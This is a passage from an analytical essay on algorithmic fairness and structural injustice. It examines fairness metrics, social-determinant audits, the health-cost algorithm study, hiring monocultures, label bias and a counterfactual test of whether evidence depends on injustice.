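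Hedden and Long mainly ask whether the algorithm is unfair. Fleisher reports that several defenders of calibration, including Long, grant that unequal false positive rates can indicate past injustice in society. Hedden adds that the best response to an unfair result may be to leave the algorithm alone and change background conditions, for example through reparations or criminal justice reform. For someone looking for structural injustice in Young's sense, these points matter more than whether the algorithm itself is unfair.

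### When the symptom misleads

A metric can be equal across groups even when the process is unjust, especially if the metric is easy to satisfy. Fleisher discusses a case from the philosopher Benjamin Eva in which a bank scores applicants by postcode alone to avoid lending to Black people. Suppose 10% of borrowers default in one postcode and 30% in another, whatever their race. The score is calibrated, even though the bank chose it to exclude Black applicants, most of whom live in the second postcode. An auditor who also compared approval rates would see a gap.

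Developers can also produce equal figures deliberately. For example, they could equalise the false positive rates of COMPAS by giving white defendants higher scores. In ProPublica's data, 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who were not rearrested had a medium or high score. Raising their false positive rate to that of Black defendants would mean flagging about 320 more of them, and no Black defendant would be better off. Fleisher calls this kind of adjustment "news management", because it changes the evidence of a problem without changing the problem. A system trained to satisfy a metric will tend to pass whether or not the institution around it is just, so the result is much weaker evidence about that institution.

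Crude thresholds, as well as unusual cases, cause false alarms. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim argue that the 80% benchmark for selection rates often flags practices that need no further scrutiny and misses others that do. They also point out that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. A small firm that hires three of ten women and four of ten men fails with a ratio of 75%, although hiring one more woman would have made the rates equal. A large firm that hires 4,100 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men passes with 82%, although chance could hardly explain a gap that size.

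A metric can also wrongly flag a decision as unfair while correctly signaling injustice in its background. In another of Fleisher's cases, a city's algorithm gives every house the highest score for lead paint, because removal is cheap and a missed house could poison a child. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead in their homes, so the same score corresponds to a higher risk for them, and calibration fails. Nobody can reasonably complain about treating every house, but an investigator who asked why the risks differ might well find a history of segregation and neglect.

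Auditors can miss some harms when they compare only the usual groups. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) adapts another of Eva's examples, about car insurance. Among drivers with a certain risk score, the young and the old have the same average risk, 3.75%, so the tool is calibrated by age at that score. But the young drivers with good credit have a risk of 2.5%, and those with bad credit have a risk of 5%. The young drivers with good credit get the same score as people twice as risky, and a comparison by age does not reveal this.

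Checking more groups helps only up to a point. Hu notes that for any imperfect tool, someone could define a group of exactly the people it gets wrong, and the tool would be miscalibrated for that group. She concludes that no statistic alone can show that an algorithm treated someone unfairly because they belong to a particular group. Her argument still allows auditors to use calibration as a diagnostic, but they need some other reason to care about one grouping more than another.

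Young's theory gives such a reason, because it directs attention to social positions. Comparing rental applicants by savings would reveal the barrier Sandy faced, which a comparison by race could miss. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, similarly urges researchers to study how automated decisions affect welfare within groups as well as between them. But to compare applicants by savings, an auditor would already have to suspect that savings mattered and have records of who had savings.

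## The proposal to measure structural injustice through social determinants

In 2026 a group of machine learning researchers proposed that auditors record conditions that belong to no particular person, such as how well a district funds its schools, in addition to facts about individual applicants, such as their savings. They call these conditions social determinants. They argue in a position paper that work on algorithmic fairness should use social determinants to quantify structural injustice, instead of looking only for discrimination by race or sex. They share Kasirzadeh's earlier concern that fairness metrics leave out the processes that produce a distribution, but they respond by proposing additional measurements.

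### What counts as a social determinant

The proponents set three conditions for a social determinant. It must describe a place or an institution, not a person. It must vary because of social arrangements, such as policies or ways of allocating resources, and the analyst must be able to explain how. The boundaries of the places or institutions must be set independently of the analysis, as those of counties and school districts are. If an analyst used software to group people into clusters by income and schooling, those clusters would not qualify.

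Redlining shows how these conditions distinguish school funding from race and zip code. Race describes a person, so it is not a social determinant. A zip code has boundaries that the analyst did not draw, but it is only a label for an area, and a lender can use it as a substitute for race. School funding per pupil meets all three conditions. It is a figure for a whole district, so it is the same for Black and white pupils there. Tax rules and state budgets determine it, and the district's borders already exist.

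School funding may also correlate with race, so a lender could misuse it just as lenders misused location. The proponents call this "proxy laundering". To prevent it, they would use social determinants only in audits unless someone documents a clear justification for using them in decisions about individuals. They also want auditors to report how closely each determinant tracks race. Finally, they want auditors to repeat the analysis with larger and smaller areas, because if a result disappears when the boundaries change, the boundaries may have produced it.

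### What comparisons by race leave out

Most fairness metrics average over places. The proponents tested what this can hide by training models to predict people's incomes from US census data. In one model, the rate of favourable predictions differed by 13 percentage points between the highest and lowest of three racial groups. Enforcing statistical parity cut the gap to 1.2 points. When the proponents divided the same predictions by how deprived people's areas were, the gap was 0.8 points in the least deprived areas, 5.9 in the middle group and 11.1 in the most deprived. In the most deprived areas, the model gave favourable predictions to 56.6% of white people, 54.5% of African Americans and 45.5% of Asians. The racial gap was widest in the most deprived areas in five of the six models they tested.

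Adding deprivation to a model's inputs did not reliably help, and in two of three comparisons it widened the gap in the most deprived areas. These results show that overall parity can hide large differences between places. Dividing people by age or occupation might also have revealed gaps, so the results don't establish that the places caused the differences.

Some researchers use causal models instead of relying only on averages. A typical causal metric tests whether a decision would have been different if the applicant's race had been different. The model might contain an arrow from race to education, representing the effects of segregated neighbourhoods and unequal schools. The proponents object that changing "race" in such a model is not the same as changing the schools. Other causal models include school quality as a step between race and the outcome, but treat it as a fixed consequence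 of race rather than something a government could alter.

Some conditions also have nothing to do with an individual's race. Suppose two districts each have equal numbers of Black and white pupils, but one spends half as much on its schools. If pupils of both races do equally badly in the poorer district, comparing pupils by race shows no gap, but comparing them by school funding does. The proponents say their approach and causal fairness metrics can complement each other.

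A counterfactual test can also start from something other than race. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) builds one for algorithms from Young's definition of structural injustice. It also cites long-term studies of residents of redlined districts, which found that people who grew up there faced a greater risk of violence as adults, even after researchers accounted for individual characteristics.

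### The college admissions model

The proponents use a mathematical model to argue that policies based only on race can create new injustice. In the model, applicants from a rich region and a poor region compete for places at a selective college, and those who don't get in can attend a college that admits all applicants. Within each region, applicants from underrepresented minorities and other applicants have the same distribution of scores, so the model leaves out racial discrimination inside schools. For any given score, the share of applicants who reach it is at least as large in the rich region as in the poor one.

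Suppose each of the two regions has 100 minority applicants and 400 others, and the college has 400 places. Minority applicants are 20% of all applicants, so a proportional share would be 80 places. The college instead reserves 1.5 times that number, or 120, which leaves 280 places for the 800 other applicants. The admission rate is therefore 60% for minority applicants and 35% for the others.

The harm that concerns the proponents is that the college may demand a higher score from a non-minority applicant in the poor region than from a minority applicant in the rich one. Let R(s) and P(s) be the shares of applicants in the rich and poor regions who score at least s. Let η be the multiplier for the quota, and let m and o be the numbers of minority and other applicants. The theorem states that the college can avoid this harm only if:

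largest value of R(s) / P(s) ≥ η / (1 + (1 − η) × m / o)

In the example, the right-hand side is 1.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.25), or about 1.71. So at some score, the share of applicants who reach it must be at least 1.71 times as large in the rich region as in the poor one. With a multiplier of 2, the ratio would have to be at least 2.67.

The proponents say the harm is "less likely" when structural injustice is more severe, because a wider gap between regions makes the condition easier to meet. But the proof shows only that the condition is necessary. Whether the harm occurs depends on the ratio at the score that the top 35% of the poor region reach. If fewer than 60% of applicants in the rich region reach that score, its minority applicants face a lower bar.

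Two imaginary countries illustrate the difference. In both, 35% of the poor region scores at least 70.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio between regions at any score | 4 | 2 |
| Share of the rich region scoring at least 70 | 50% | 63% |
| Ratio at a score of 70 | 1.43 | 1.80 |
| Does the harm occur? | Yes | No |

Both countries meet the condition, but only Country 1 has the harm. Country 1 also has the larger maximum ratio, perhaps because very few people in its poor region get top scores. The proponents' conclusion holds if the gap between regions widens at every score, but it does not follow from a larger maximum alone. The model also contains no probabilities, so it gives no basis for calling the harm more or less "likely".

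The proof also relies on an unusual quota, which sets a separate bar for each group in each region so that 60% of minority applicants and 35% of the others get in from each region. The college therefore admits 200 people from each region, however unequal the regions' schools are. A wider gap between the schools lowers the bar in the poor region relative to the rich one, but nobody there has a better chance of admission.

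A simpler quota would have one bar for all minority applicants and another for everyone else. In the example, the bar for non-minority applicants from the poor region would always be higher than the bar for minority applicants from the rich region. A wider gap between regions would also leave the poor region with fewer places. Both results support the proponents' warning that a racial quota can burden disadvantaged people outside the favoured group, but the paradox does not arise under this simpler quota.

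The US Supreme Court ruled against strict racial quotas in 1978 and effectively banned race-conscious admissions in 2023. The proponents also analyse two other policies. The first gives minority applicants extra credit in a broader review of each application. Under further assumptions about the shape of the score distributions and the size of the credit, this raises minority applicants' chances more in the rich region than in the poor one. The second admits the top students from every area, as Texas does with the top 10% of each high school class. In the model, this moves places from the rich region to the poor one for both groups. For example, if each region had 500 people and a single bar would have admitted 260 from the rich region and 140 from the poor one, admitting the top 40% of each would move 60 places.

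### The evidence about places

To show that race and sex don't capture all disadvantage, the proponents compared African American women in different parts of California. Using 2023 census survey data, they grouped areas of at least 100,000 residents by the Area Deprivation Index, which combines 17 measures of income, education, housing and similar conditions. The women's median annual income was $38,000 in low-deprivation areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in high-deprivation areas.

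Race and sex cannot explain this difference, since they are the same for everyone compared. But the comparison does not show that living in a deprived area lowers a woman's income, because women who earn more can afford to live elsewhere.

Another problem is that the index the proponents used ranks areas almost entirely by home values and income. It is the version from the Neighborhood Atlas, a website that the University of Wisconsin maintains. In *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, Petterson (2023) found that this version combines the 17 measures without first converting them to a common scale. A median home value of $96,800 therefore adds thousands of points to an area's raw score, while an unemployment rate of 11% adds about a hundredth of a point. In Petterson's example, home values and income account for 98.8% of the score. People in the areas ranked as "deprived"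 would therefore be expected to earn less.

The Neighborhood Atlas has since updated its index but has not fixed this error, according to Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf (2026), in *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices*. They built a corrected version and found that the two indices differed by at least 20 percentile points in 26% of about 236,000 small census areas. Where the indices differed most, the corrected one was more closely related to life expectancy.

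The error matters for cases like Sandy's. Petterson reports that the Neighborhood Atlas places nearly all of Washington, DC, in the three least deprived tenths of the country because homes there are expensive. If developers renovated Sandy's neighbourhood and home values rose, the index would probably show falling deprivation while tenants were losing their homes.

The proponents also examined about 54,000 breast screening records from 2012 to 2022, covering some 45,000 patients at OSF HealthCare, a health system with hospitals and clinics in urban and rural areas. White women in the most deprived quarter of the index had their first screening more than three years later on average than white women in the least deprived quarter, and the medians differed by nearly five years. The health system used the same screening guideline everywhere, so different official advice does not explain the gap.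 Poor transport or a lack of nearby clinics might explain it, as might differences in the ages of the women living in each area or in how many had already been screened elsewhere.

The proponents then simulated the effect of earlier screening on 100,000 imaginary people in each region, using national cancer rates to determine whether and when each person developed breast cancer. A screening counted as an early detection if it took place no later than the onset of the disease. When all 10,000 available screenings went to the poor region, there were 1,367 early detections on average if people there were first screened at the ages typical of that region. If they were first screened at the ages typical of the rich region, there were 1,461, an increase of about 7%.

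This increase shows what earlier screening could do, but not how to get people screened earlier. The simulation gives people in the poor region the screening ages of the rich one. It does not test whether a new clinic or bus route would change when they are screened. The proponents say in a footnote that they are not making causal claims about structural barriers, but elsewhere they write that the simulation shows the benefits of policies that improve social determinants, which goes further than the footnote allows.

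A study of schools in Wisconsin gives better support for focusing on places. The state uses software to estimate each student's risk of dropping out. The study's lead author, Juan Perdomo, told The Markup (2023) that in a state as segregated as Wisconsin, data about entire schools or districts predict dropout just as reliably. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2025) describes dropout as structurally determined and questions how much individual predictions add when inequality is high. If this is right, the state could direct money to struggling schools without scoring any student.

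Health researchers have reached a similar view. Srivathsa and Rose (2026), in *Perspective*, recommend considering social conditions at every stage of building a medical algorithm. They add that in many cases there may be no algorithm that promotes equity, so someone also has to deal with the root causes.

### A process or another distribution

The proponents suggest a new metric called social determinant parity, which compares outcomes across places with different conditions. In its simplest form, where C is the level of a condition such as school funding, it holds when:

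P(D = 1 | C = low) = P(D = 1 | C = high)

This is statistical parity applied to places instead of groups, and it has the same limits. The agency with 600 flats for 1,000 applicants could satisfy it and still leave 400 people without a home. Critics who call social determinants "just another" sensitive attribute are right about this formula.

The proponents reply that they want to identify conditions that governments can change, not just equalize predictions across groups. They therefore recommend tracking gaps over time and building causal models that treat school funding, pollution and similar conditions as possible targets of policy. Such a model could help estimate how many more pupils would finish school if a district had more money. This approach is much closer to Young's concerns than parity is. She would also have asked why funding depends on local property values, who made that rule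 and who benefits from keeping it.

*Conceptualizing and Measuring Systemic Racism* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes inequalities within institutions as "midstream consequences" of racism that operates further upstream. Unequal school funding is midstream in this sense because it results from earlier decisions and affects what happens later. The requirement to explain why a determinant varies directs attention to upstream causes. But the explanation is a written account that accompanies the metric, and an error in it would not change the metric's value.

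Young thought that decision-making procedures and the division of labour fit poorly into the language of distribution, but both can meet the definition of a social determinant. In her waste plant case, the town had no right to refuse the plant. This was a condition of a place, created by state law, and the town's borders were already fixed. An auditor could list every town without such a right, and could also record which offices make clerks type at a monitored speed all day.

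An auditor who compares places only with one another would miss a problem they all share. If the state denied every town a say, or if every office monitored its typists, the auditor would find no gap between them. To find the problem, the auditor would need a standard that doesn't depend on comparison, such as that residents should have a part in decisions about dangerous plants. Young's theory supplies such a standard, and the auditor can then use a social determinant to count the places that fall short of it.

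Brown and colleagues suggest more direct ways to study power and process. Researchers can examine policies, such as bans on affirmative action, or use surveys and organisational records to find out who holds power and how they use it. One study they describe traced a sequence of events from twentieth-century redlining to life expectancy today. It tested how much later practices accounted for the connection, including urban renewal, school segregation and the undervaluing of homes in Black neighbourhoods. This is a statistical version of the explanation Young wanted for any gap between groups, although it depends on researchers choosing the right steps in the sequence.

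Brown and colleagues also favour measures that combine data on many institutions. One measure of racism across seven institutions explained differences in health much better than any of its parts alone. But a low score means only that a place does better than others on what researchers measured, and Brown and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough.

Building such an index is hard. In *Developing an Index to Measure Structural Racism*, Amissah, Crump and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts, including leaders of community organisations, which conditions an index for Black and Hispanic Americans should include. Three rounds of review produced 144 indicators. Choosing them involved much judgment, since an indicator passed the first round if four panelists rated it as strongly or very important. The researchers then struggled to find local data, because agencies published figures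 at different intervals, documented them poorly or did not break them down by small areas, and they have not yet produced a finished index.

### Measuring the combined effect of many decisions

Sandy lost her home because many separate decisions added up. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of this kind in about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that all used the hiring platform pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model for each position either recommends them or doesn't. Employers rarely consider anyone without a recommendation.

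The researchers counted how many people were not recommended for any position they applied for, then compared this with what would happen if the decisions were independent. On average, the models rejected about 42% of applications. If each position independently rejected applicants at that rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, but 10% were. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. The researchers' own baseline accounts for differences in rejection rates between positions, and the observed rate was higher for every number of applications.

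Part of the reason is that pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them, so one bad performance can affect every application that year. Some employers also shared the same model. The researchers also calculated how 939 applicants would have fared with 495 different models, and each would have been recommended by at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, people had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

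This measure is closer to Young's concerns than a comparison of acceptance rates at one firm, because employers may together shut some people out even when each uses a legal service in a normal way. The measure also identifies those people without first sorting them by race or sex.

It is less clear how much of the effect comes from sharing a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which 108 large American companies received 83,000 fictitious applications, and rejections matched the independent baseline. But the experimenters designed those résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and someone who lacks a skill that many employers want may be rejected by many of them even if each uses its own test. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the shared vendor from real differences between applicants.

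The measurement was possible because one company held the records of 156 employers, but nobody has a similar record of every landlord who turned Sandy away.

Other researchers study structure as networks. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses "structural" for any setting where relationships shape results, including social networks, road systems and rankings. A navigation app, for example, might speed up traffic overall but divert customers from the shops in one neighbourhood. This resembles the idea of unintended collective results that Young took from Sartre. But Ferrara's definition covers relationships whether or not they involve domination or deprivation, so a network measure can't identify which effects are wrong without a theory of justice.

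*Perceived Fairness in Networks* (Charpentier, 2025) models how people judge fairness by comparing themselves with those they know. Even when a decision rule meets the usual fairness criteria, perceived discrimination can persist or grow if people mostly know others like themselves. This complicates Silva's suggestion that people could uncover injustice by comparing their experiences, because what they find depends partly on whom they know.

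Even a good measure of combined rejections does not determine what would count as an improvement. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses Kathleen Creel's argument that people whom every firm rejects could reasonably object to a shared algorithm. The objection holds only if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than shift it to other people. If each firm used a different algorithm, everyone might have a better chance of at least one interview, but there would be no more jobs.

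## When the recorded outcome is itself a product of injustice

Bommasani and colleagues could count rejections without deciding whether any of them was a mistake. Most auditors must decide, so they compare an algorithm's decisions with a record of what happened next, such as a default or an arrest, but that record may itself be the result of injustice.

Error balance and calibration both depend on the recorded outcome, the target variable Y. Statistical parity compares only the decisions, so it does not use Y. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that an algorithm can satisfy calibration and error balance and still preserve a bias in the record, for example if the police are quicker to decide that members of a minority have broken their parole.

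Suppose that two neighbourhoods have 1,000 people each, and 300 people in each commit an offence next year. The police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest 240 of its offenders, but they arrest only 120 in the second. They never arrest an innocent person. An algorithm that predicted every arrest correctly would have no false positives or false negatives when measured against arrest records, and it would be perfectly calibrated to them. But it would miss 20% of the actual offenders in the first neighbourhood and 60% in the second.

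Statistical parity would at least reveal a gap, since the algorithm flags 24% of one neighbourhood and 12% of the other. But the gap would be the same if the police caught every offender and the first neighbourhood had twice as many offenders. Adjusting the algorithm to flag equal shares would not remove the influence of the arrest data, because the algorithm would still use it to choose whom to flag within each neighbourhood.

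### Health spending as a measure of need

The best-known case of a misleading target variable comes from American health care. Many health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year in the United States. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the largest of these tools.

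They obtained the scores that a large academic hospital used from 2013 to 2015, along with the patients' insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, all insured. Many appeared in more than one year, so there were about 100,000 yearly records. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

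The software used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of need. The table compares Black and white patients with the same scores.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
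| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The first two rows show that the score was roughly calibrated for cost, so it would have passed an audit against its own target variable. The third row repeats the check with diagnosed chronic conditions as the outcome. At the programme's threshold, Black patients had 26% more of these conditions than white patients. Test results also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

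Statistical parity would have been misleading here. Black patients accounted for about 12% of the yearly records but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the software selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. They were so much sicker that even this higher rate was too low, but an auditor who looked only at selection rates might have concluded that the software favoured them.

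The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference averaged $1,801 a year. A score that predicts cost accurately for both groups therefore understates how ill the Black patients are.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in spending. Even with insurance, poor patients may have no easy way to reach a clinic, or may be unable to leave work or find childcare. Some doctors perceive and treat Black patients differently. Many Black patients distrust the health system, partly because of the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the preventive care they were offered than those assigned to a white doctor.

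Much of this fits Young's account. Discrimination contributes, but so do bus routes, working hours and an ordinary commercial decision. The manufacturer had a reason to predict cost, since the programme was partly meant to save money. Its competitors did much the same, and when the Society of Actuaries reviewed ten widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

### Changing the target

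Obermeyer and colleagues first simulated a selection without the racial gap in health. They compared the white patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it, swapped them if the Black patient was sicker, and repeated this until the two were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure is a benchmark, not the effect of a real algorithm, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no software could know in advance.

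They then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the target variable. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own data from 3.7 million insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

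The doctors who made the final decisions had corrected much less. Black patients made up 19.2% of those the hospital enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients at each score whom a health-based model predicted to be sickest.

Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish the patients' records, so they released artificial records with similar statistical properties, which other researchers have used since. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, very close to the actual average of 1.36. But the predictions were too high for healthier patients, and 0.78 conditions too low for patients with high blood pressure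 and many earlier illnesses.

About half of the Black patients' records were in this sicker group, compared with a third of the white patients' records, so an error affecting everyone in the group harmed Black patients more overall. Within the group, the score also understated illness more for Black patients than for white patients, by 0.61 conditions.

Modenesi and colleagues trained one model on cost and another on health. Training on health reduced the overall racial gap by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. The cost model also overstated women's illnesses by 0.73 conditions more than men's, an error that training on health removed and that a comparison by race would have missed. These results come from the artificial records, and the gaps among the real patients may have been different.

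Finding a bad target may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for comparing possible targets and demonstrates it on this case with a sample of 1,024 patients. But the method can only compare targets that someone has recorded.

Health records have a similar weakness to spending records, because a condition appears in them only if a doctor has diagnosed it. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) cites an estimate that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured Americans with diabetes. If 100 of every 1,000 people in each group had diabetes, the records would show 71 cases per 1,000 uninsured people and 84 per 1,000 insured people. Software trained on these records would wrongly predict that uninsured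 people are less likely to have diabetes.

A statistician can correct for this, but only with an estimate of how often doctors miss the disease in each group, which the diagnoses alone do not provide. Patients' reports of their own health are one source of that information. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (2024) compares such reports with patients' electronic records and finds that the records are more reliable for people with better access to care. If Black patients in the hospital study also had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap in health was larger than Obermeyer and colleagues measured.

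### From research funding to the clinic

In *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, Lin and Chen (2022) treat the decision to predict spending as one step in a longer process. They follow medical algorithms through four stages: choosing a problem, collecting data, designing and testing the algorithm, and using it.

Funding affects which problems researchers choose. Cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white Americans, receives 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, a similarly severe disease that mostly affects Black Americans. Developers also need large sets of digital records, which rich countries are more likely to have.

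The available data limit whom an algorithm works well for. Most of the American medical data used to train algorithms come from California, Massachusetts and New York. One of the largest databases for diagnosing skin cancer has a disproportionate share of images from light-skinned people. Developers often treat a doctor's diagnosis as the correct answer, although doctors may be less accurate with patients of a kind they rarely see.

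Design choices can add to the problem. One tool estimated a woman's chance of giving birth vaginally after an earlier caesarean, and its estimates were lower for Black and Hispanic women than for white women. Lin and Chen think unequal medical care may explain the difference in success rates. If so, a new algorithm that used these estimates as an input would treat the effects of poor care as facts about the women.

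Hospitals may also use the finished tool differently. A rich hospital can use it to assist a specialist, while a poor one may have to rely on it because it has no specialist. Even if the tool misses 5% of cancers at both hospitals, a larger share may go undetected at the poor one because it has no specialist to catch the missed cases.

As in Sandy's housing market, many people can contribute to the result while doing their jobs normally. A metric can detect some of their contributions. For example, an auditor who compared a skin cancer tool's error rates on light and dark skin would probably notice the effect of the unbalanced images. But no audit of existing tools would reveal that nobody had built one for sickle cell anaemia. Someone could find this out by comparing research budgets, but that comparison, though also quantitative, would not measure any algorithm's decisions.

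### Proxies for race

Injustice can affect a prediction through its inputs as well as its target. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (Kassam and Marino 2022) discusses proxy discrimination, in which an algorithm with no information about race produces worse results for a racial group because it uses something correlated with race. Redlining was an intentional form of this, but proxy discrimination by algorithms is often unintentional, because nobody knows in advance which of hundreds of inputs will reflect the effects of race.

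Their examples include car insurance. A Dutch insurer has customers install a device that records where, when and how fast they drive, and it adjusts the price accordingly. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil points out that someone with a badly paid job and irregular shifts may have to drive through dangerous areas at dangerous hours, and would therefore pay more. Low-income drivers also tend to make more claims because they cannot afford small losses. Black Americans are poorer on average, so they would bear more of these costs, although the insurer never asked about race.

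An algorithm can accurately predict an outcome that injustice produced. Suppose a company promotes Black employees less often because of racism, and it screens applicants with an algorithm that predicts promotion perfectly. The algorithm makes no errors, so it satisfies calibration and error balance, but it recommends Black applicants less often. Statistical parity would reveal this gap.

Kassam and Marino think an algorithm could satisfy any parity metric and still be discriminatory, because the same treatment can do more damage to people who are already worse off. They propose to call the use of an algorithm racially discriminatory if it harms marginalised people in ways that add to racial inequality. Drawing on the legal scholar Aziz Huq, they conclude that a court might require a higher risk score to detain a Black suspect than a white one, because wrongful imprisonment does more harm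 to Black communities.

Hellman objects that a benefit to some members of a group cannot make up for treating other members unfairly. Kassam and Marino reply that fairness may not be the central value in opposing racism. They thereby concede that fairness and opposing racism can conflict. Their reply also fits Young's view that equal treatment may preserve an unjust structure.

Whether deleting proxies helps to prevent proxy discrimination depends on how the recorded outcome differs from the true one. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use "label bias" for a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the one that matters. They imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a more heavily policed area. If the areas are otherwise similar, that person has probably committed fewer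 offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. That person is therefore less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the algorithm makes it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

They derive a general condition. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded one, Z the input in question and X the other inputs. If the algorithm's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out reduces the average squared error in predicting Y whenever these two quantities have opposite signs:

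E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]

Each quantity measures whether a higher Z tends to go with a higher or a lower outcome among people with the same X. In the policing example, Y is offending, Y′ is arrest and Z is the level of policing.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on the artificial hospital records. They kept cost as the target but removed past spending, race, sex and age from the inputs. At every programme size, the model with fewer inputs selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients, than the full model did.

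In other cases, leaving race out does harm. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a risk score that uses family history, which is less completely recorded for Black people. Without race, the algorithm understated their risk. Adding race improved its calibration and raised the Black share of people in the top half of predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. Including race helped the algorithm adjust for a fault in one of its inputs.

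Applying the condition requires knowing something about the true outcome. The hospital had diagnoses and blood tests to compare with its spending. For crime, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to invent the true outcomes under various assumptions, because no data set shows who offended without being caught.

### A test of whether evidence depends on injustice

Some records are accurate, and some inputs really do predict the outcome, but only because of past injustice. Michele Loi, Marcello Di Bello and Nicolò Cangiotti propose a test for such cases in *Evidence Without Injustice*. It has four steps:

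1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a society much like this one but without that mechanism, and ask whether the evidence would still indicate the outcome.
4. If it would, the evidence passes. Otherwise it fails.

In their main example, Loi and his co-authors compare two ways of deploying police. One algorithm sends patrols to places with high recorded crime. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city and sends officers when someone reports a violent crime nearby. If violent crime is concentrated in minority neighbourhoods, both systems send more officers there, and innocent residents face more mistaken stops. Many people still find the first system less fair. Loi and his co-authors argue that the usual metrics cannot explain why, because the intuition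 would remain even if both systems had equal error rates.

They argue that past crime predicts future crime in these neighbourhoods because of a chain of causes that includes redlining, segregation, underfunded schools and concentrated poverty. Without those injustices, crime would be spread more evenly and old records would predict it poorly, so this evidence fails their test. Camera footage of a robbery passes because a camera would still record the robbery in a just society. Some crime records also pass, such as records of pickpocketing in crowded stations, because pickpockets would work there in any society. Tools such as COMPAS fail because they rely on past arrests and similar facts that reflect disadvantage.

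The test also distinguishes between medical cases. Suppose a hospital wants to give a scarce drug to the patients who will benefit most. A genetic variant that stops the drug from working passes the test. Diabetes that makes the drug less effective also passes, even if injustice contributed to it, because the biological effect would be the same in a just society. Unstable housing fails the test. It predicts poor results because people without a settled home miss appointments or have nowhere to store medicine.

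Evidence that fails the test can still be used. Loi and his co-authors want organisations to be more cautious about using it to punish or restrict people, but think the failure is an extra reason to use it to help them. The hospital should not refuse the drug to patients with unstable housing, but it could offer them transport and a place to store their medicine. A city could use its crime records to decide where to put street lights.

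The test is difficult to apply because nobody can observe a just society. Himmelreich and Lim raised this problem about comparing Emily and Lakisha as job applicants. The test requires less, because it concerns a general link between evidence and outcome rather than how two particular people would have turned out. Loi and his co-authors say that reasonable confidence is enough. In a just society, witnesses could surely still report a crime, while a lender could probably infer much less about creditworthiness from a postcode.

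Cases are harder to judge when only part of the evidence's value depends on injustice. Suppose one past conviction triples a person's chance of another today, but would only double it in a just society. The conviction would still be evidence in that society, but weaker evidence. The authors reject the neighbourhood crime records because the records' value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies, but that standard would rule out most social data. It would be more useful to ask how much of the evidence's value depends on injustice, although that is harder to estimate.

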